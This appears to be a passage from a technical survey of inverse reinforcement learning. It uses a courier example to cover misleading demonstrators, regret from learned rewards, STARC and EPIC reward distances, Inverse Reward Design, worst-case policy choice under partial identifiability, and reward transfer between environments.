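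### Demonstrators who mislead

In an assistance game, the human never gains by misleading the robot, because they share a reward. When interests differ, the agent may prefer the observer to infer something false. Suppose the town will watch the courier for 100 trips and then close the park road for the next 1,000, unless it infers from those trips that he prefers the park by at least 4 units. If he knows the rule, he can try to keep the road open by taking the park on 98% of trips, instead of the 88% that his true preference of 2 units would produce.

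This means going through the park on some mornings when the market would have suited him better. If his variation comes from hidden shocks, he loses about 0.07 units per trip by pretending, or 7 units in all. Keeping the park road open is worth 2.1 units per trip to him, or more than 2,000 over the following period. The town cannot detect the pretence from his trips, because an honest courier with a preference of 4 would produce the same record. Observing another 1,000 trips would not deter him either, since he would lose only about 70 units by pretending.

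The guarantees for active learning do not cover an agent that misleads the learner, because Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower responds to each policy according to its true payoffs. A poacher would violate that assumption by staying away from the lake while the rangers were learning, so that they would later patrol elsewhere.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, let the learner and the expert each have any reward, as when a car and a pedestrian meet at a crossing. Their method alternates between inferring the expert's reward from recent encounters and improving the learner's policy for the next ones. They prove that it converges, and in four experiments it performed about as well as methods with more information. But their expert also acts on its true reward in each encounter and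 does not try to influence what the learner will infer for later encounters.

The town could remove the courier's incentive by attaching a fee to the claim. Access to the park road is worth about 4.0 units per trip to a courier who prefers the park by 4 units, but only 2.1 to this one. If the town offered to keep the road open for a fee worth 3 units per trip, a courier with the stronger preference would accept and this one would refuse.

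## Acting on an inferred reward or constraint

People usually infer a reward so they can use it to control something, such as a delivery robot. A planning program searches for the policy with the highest total inferred reward. That policy can lead the robot into situations the data hardly covered, where the inferred reward may be badly wrong.

### Good fit, bad behaviour

Suppose the courier rates 1,000 of his recorded trips, and a program learns the value of each road from his ratings.

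| Road | Share of recorded trips | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| Market | 11.9% | −2 | −2 |
| Ford through the river | 0.1% | −8 | 1 |

The learned value of the ford is wrong by 9 units, but only one trip in 1,000 went that way, so the average error is 0.009. New trips recorded the same way would show the same small error on average. But a robot that maximises the learned value takes the ford every time and loses 8 units per trip. This loss is the *regret* of acting on the learned reward, measured by the true reward against the best available policy.

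Average error does limit regret if the data cover every option well enough. The regret is at most the error on the best road plus the error on the road the robot takes. If the average error is ε and every road makes up at least a share p_min of the data, then

regret ≤ ε / p_min.

Here the limit is 0.009/0.001 = 9 units, which is too large to be useful. If the ford had made up 10% of the recorded trips, the same average error would have limited the regret to 0.09 units. For tasks with many steps and a discount factor β, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2ε/[p_min(1 − β)], where p_min is the share of the rarest state-action pair. With a million pairs, p_min is at most one in a million, so the average error would have to be extremely small for the limit to be useful.

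Keeping the robot's choices close to the courier's recorded choices also helps. If the robot can take each road at most ten times as often as the courier did, it uses the ford on at most 1% of trips and loses 0.08 units per trip there.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out problems with two other obvious ways to check a learned reward. Subtracting it from the true reward value by value is misleading, because doubling a reward changes all its values but not how it ranks policies. Training a robot on the learned reward and scoring its behaviour by the true one takes a lot of computation, and if the robot does badly, the cause may be the training rather than the reward.

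### Measuring the distance between two rewards

STARC distances compare rewards by how they rank policies. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the parts of each reward that do not affect the ranking. One way is to pick any fixed policy π, such as tossing a coin at every corner, calculate its value V^π under the reward, and replace r(s, a) with c(s, a) = r(s, a) − V^π(s) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′). Potential shaping by h lowers V^π by h, so its effects on c cancel.
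2. Divide c by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, so that the unit of the reward does not matter.
3. Take half the length of the difference between the two results. As in the results on misspecification, 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 the exact opposite.

The courier's reward A is −3 in the market and −1 in the park, and reward B is −3 for the left turn and −1 for the right. Again without discounting, coin-tossing from home is worth −2 under either reward. In the old town, the left turn comes to 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 under reward A and −3 + 2 + 0 = −1 under reward B. The right turn comes to 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 under A and −1 + 2 + 0 = 1 under B. The later steps all come to 0, so the distance between the two rewards is 0.

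After the two turns swap destinations, reward A gives the left turn 1 and the right turn −1, while reward B still gives −1 and 1. The distance between them is now 1, the maximum. A STARC distance applies to only one environment, so a distance of 0 in the old town does not show that a reward will transfer. An engineer who knows the new town's transitions can compute the distance with those instead.

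The distance limits how much harm one reward can do when another is the true one. Suppose a robot switches from one policy to a second that the learned reward ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under the true reward is at most

U × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. For a single choice among three roads, U can be about 2.3, so a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 2.3% of the gap between the best road and the worst. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch does serious harm. In the example with the ford, the distance is 0.89 although the average error was only 0.009.

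An older measure, EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not use the transition probabilities. It removes shaping by computing

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[βR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − βR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random, independently of each other. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), with ρ the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. Because the draws are independent, they include impossible moves, such as a jump from home straight to the destination. If two rewards both give −1,000 for that jump, they correlate almost perfectly even if they rank the roads in opposite orders. EPIC does limit regret relative to the overall size of the reward, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it does not limit regret relative to what is at stake in a given environment.

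Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching STARC distance. Estimates from samples can be much less exact. In a simulated robot arm, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the five test rewards in the expected order.

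Computing any of these distances requires knowing both rewards. A researcher can use them to test an inference method on simulated agents whose reward is known, or to measure how far apart the candidates in a feasible set are. A researcher can't use them to check a reward inferred from a real courier, because the courier's true reward is unknown.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way as learned ones. A designer typically tries a reward in a few environments and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) suggests that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it based on the environments she had in mind.

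In their example, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it. Let w be the weights of her true reward and w̃ the weights she writes down. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(κ w · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the feature total the robot collects in the *training* environment when it acts on w̃, and κ measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

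P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(κ w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) sums exp(κ w · φ̃) over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose she could have given grass a weight of −0.2 or +0.2. With −0.2 the robot crosses no grass in training, and with +0.2 it crosses five squares, with everything else equal. If κ is 1 and her true weight is −0.2, she writes −0.2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If her true weight is +0.2, she writes −0.2 with probability 27%. She is therefore 2.7 times as likely to write −0.2 if she dislikes grass as if she likes it. The robot's beliefs about lava don't change when it reads the reward, because the training environment has no lava and every reward she could have written leads to zero lava squares.

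Summing over every reward the designer could have written usually takes too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of these rewards or run maximum-entropy IRL as if the designer had given κ demonstrations in the training environment.

They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of each test map. In the harder tests, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. It sampled several candidate rewards from its posterior and chose the route whose lowest score under any of them was highest. The robot avoided lava far better than one that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

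A further test used two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor the designer's reward referred to, so it went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

This caution can make a robot miss large rewards. Suppose that under 99 of 100 equally likely candidate rewards, taking a short cut across an unfamiliar surface gains 5 units, and under the last it loses 1 unit. A robot that plans for the worst case stays off the surface, although crossing it would gain 4.94 units on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect to remedy this by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also depends on the true reward being among the candidates, and its model of designers'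 mistakes has not been checked against people.

### Choosing a policy when several rewards fit

The courier's feasible set leaves a similar choice. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare sources of data with later uses of the reward. Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent for the intended use. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that this test is hard to apply and gives only a yes or a no. They propose calculating how large the loss can be.

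Let ℓ(r, x) be the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. Their rule picks the decision whose largest loss is smallest:

min over x, max over feasible r, of ℓ(r, x).

They call the resulting loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use.

Suppose a robot has to drive for the courier in the rebuilt town, where the left turn leads to the park. The observer knows that the courier's dislikes of the left turn and of the market add up to 2 units and that neither is negative. The left turn is better by 2 units if the courier dislikes only the market, and worse by 2 units if he dislikes only the turn.

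| Rule | What the robot does | Loss if he dislikes the market | Loss if he dislikes the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt reward A | Always turns left | 0 | 2 |
| Adopt reward B | Always turns right | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case | Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 |
| Average, with 80% belief in reward A | Always turns left | 0 | 2 |
| Ask him first | Takes the better turn | 0 | 0 |

The uninformativeness is 1 unit per trip. If that is too much, the observer needs more data, but not necessarily enough to identify the reward. Learning that the market accounts for at least half of the 2 units would reduce the uninformativeness to 0, because the left turn would then never be worse.

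The worst-case rule works only if the candidate rewards are bounded. If the courier might value the left turn at 100 units and the market at −102, the coin toss could lose him 101 units per trip. The calculation is also hard in general, and Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm only for judging how much better one policy is than another.

Planning for the lowest average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, since a policy's value is linear in the reward. Computing that average requires a prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a prior for observers who know nothing beyond the demonstrations. They show that the usual choice, a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data.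 Their prior instead bounds state values and action advantages, which makes all the policies they consider equally likely in the observed environment.

With this prior, the average feasible reward, or *centroid*, for a softmax agent is the scaled log policy. Each feasible reward is the scaled log policy plus terms in the freely chosen state values V, and these terms cancel in the average because the prior gives V and −V equal weight. For a perfectly optimal agent, the centroid is equivalent to a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there.

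Planning with this reward mostly repeats the agent's actions. One simulation reversed the direction in which each arrow action moved the agent on a grid, and the resulting policy largely repeated the expert's arrows. For the courier, the centroid favours the right turn, so the robot keeps turning right after the junction changes and drives through the market. This is correct only if he dislikes the turn he avoided. The prior treats policies evenly in the old town, but it doesn't indicate whether people tend to dislike places or turns. An observer who knows anything about couriers should use that knowledge.

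If the observer is 80% sure that he dislikes the market, the robot turns left and loses 0.4 units per trip on average. A question that revealed whether he dislikes it would therefore be worth 40 units over 100 trips.

Kim and colleagues' method retains every reward that is consistent with limits on several demonstrators' losses. To choose one, they take a baseline policy known to be poor and select the reward under which the demonstrators outperform it by the most. They tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly optimal policy's loss under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

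They also suggest a penalty that makes actions nobody demonstrated look worse than the best one. The penalty would have kept the robot off the ford if no courier had ever used the ford, but it would also keep the robot off a good new road.

A robot that is uncertain about a constraint should weigh losses in the same way. Suppose it gains 2 units by entering an open market and loses 50 by entering a closed one. Entering is worthwhile on average only if the market has less than a 2/52, or 3.8%, chance of being closed. In the earlier example, a single park trip left an 8% chance that the market was closed, which is enough to keep the robot out. A robot that plans for the worst case would stay out even at 1%.

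### Transferring a reward to a new environment

The simplest way to transfer a reward is to estimate it in one environment, treat the estimate as exact, and plan with it in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors in the estimate then carry over into the plan. In the paper's setting, an expert gives demonstrations in a source environment, such as a test track, and a learner has to act in a target environment, such as city streets. The transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature may all differ between the two. The learner is given recorded transitions from both environments but no rewards.

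Two equations describe the problem. The first determines the reward from the expert's choices, after an anchor has fixed either one reward in each state or an average of that state's rewards. The second, the soft Bellman equation in the target environment, uses that reward, so any error left over from the first enters it directly, and halving the error only halves its effect.

Hao and colleagues solve both equations together, so the target equation also influences the reward estimate and corrects for source errors in proportion to how much they matter in the target. Small errors in solving the source equation then affect the target values only through their squares and products, so halving the errors cuts this effect to about a quarter. Sampling errors from both sets of transitions remain. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this comparison.

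The correction requires more from the data because the source records must cover the states and actions that the best target policy will use. If that coverage is thin, the error bound becomes very large. For example, records from an expert who never drove in the rain on the test track would provide little basis for correcting errors about wet streets.

With unlimited data, the two approaches give the same answer. The joint method therefore reduces statistical error but does nothing about a false anchor.
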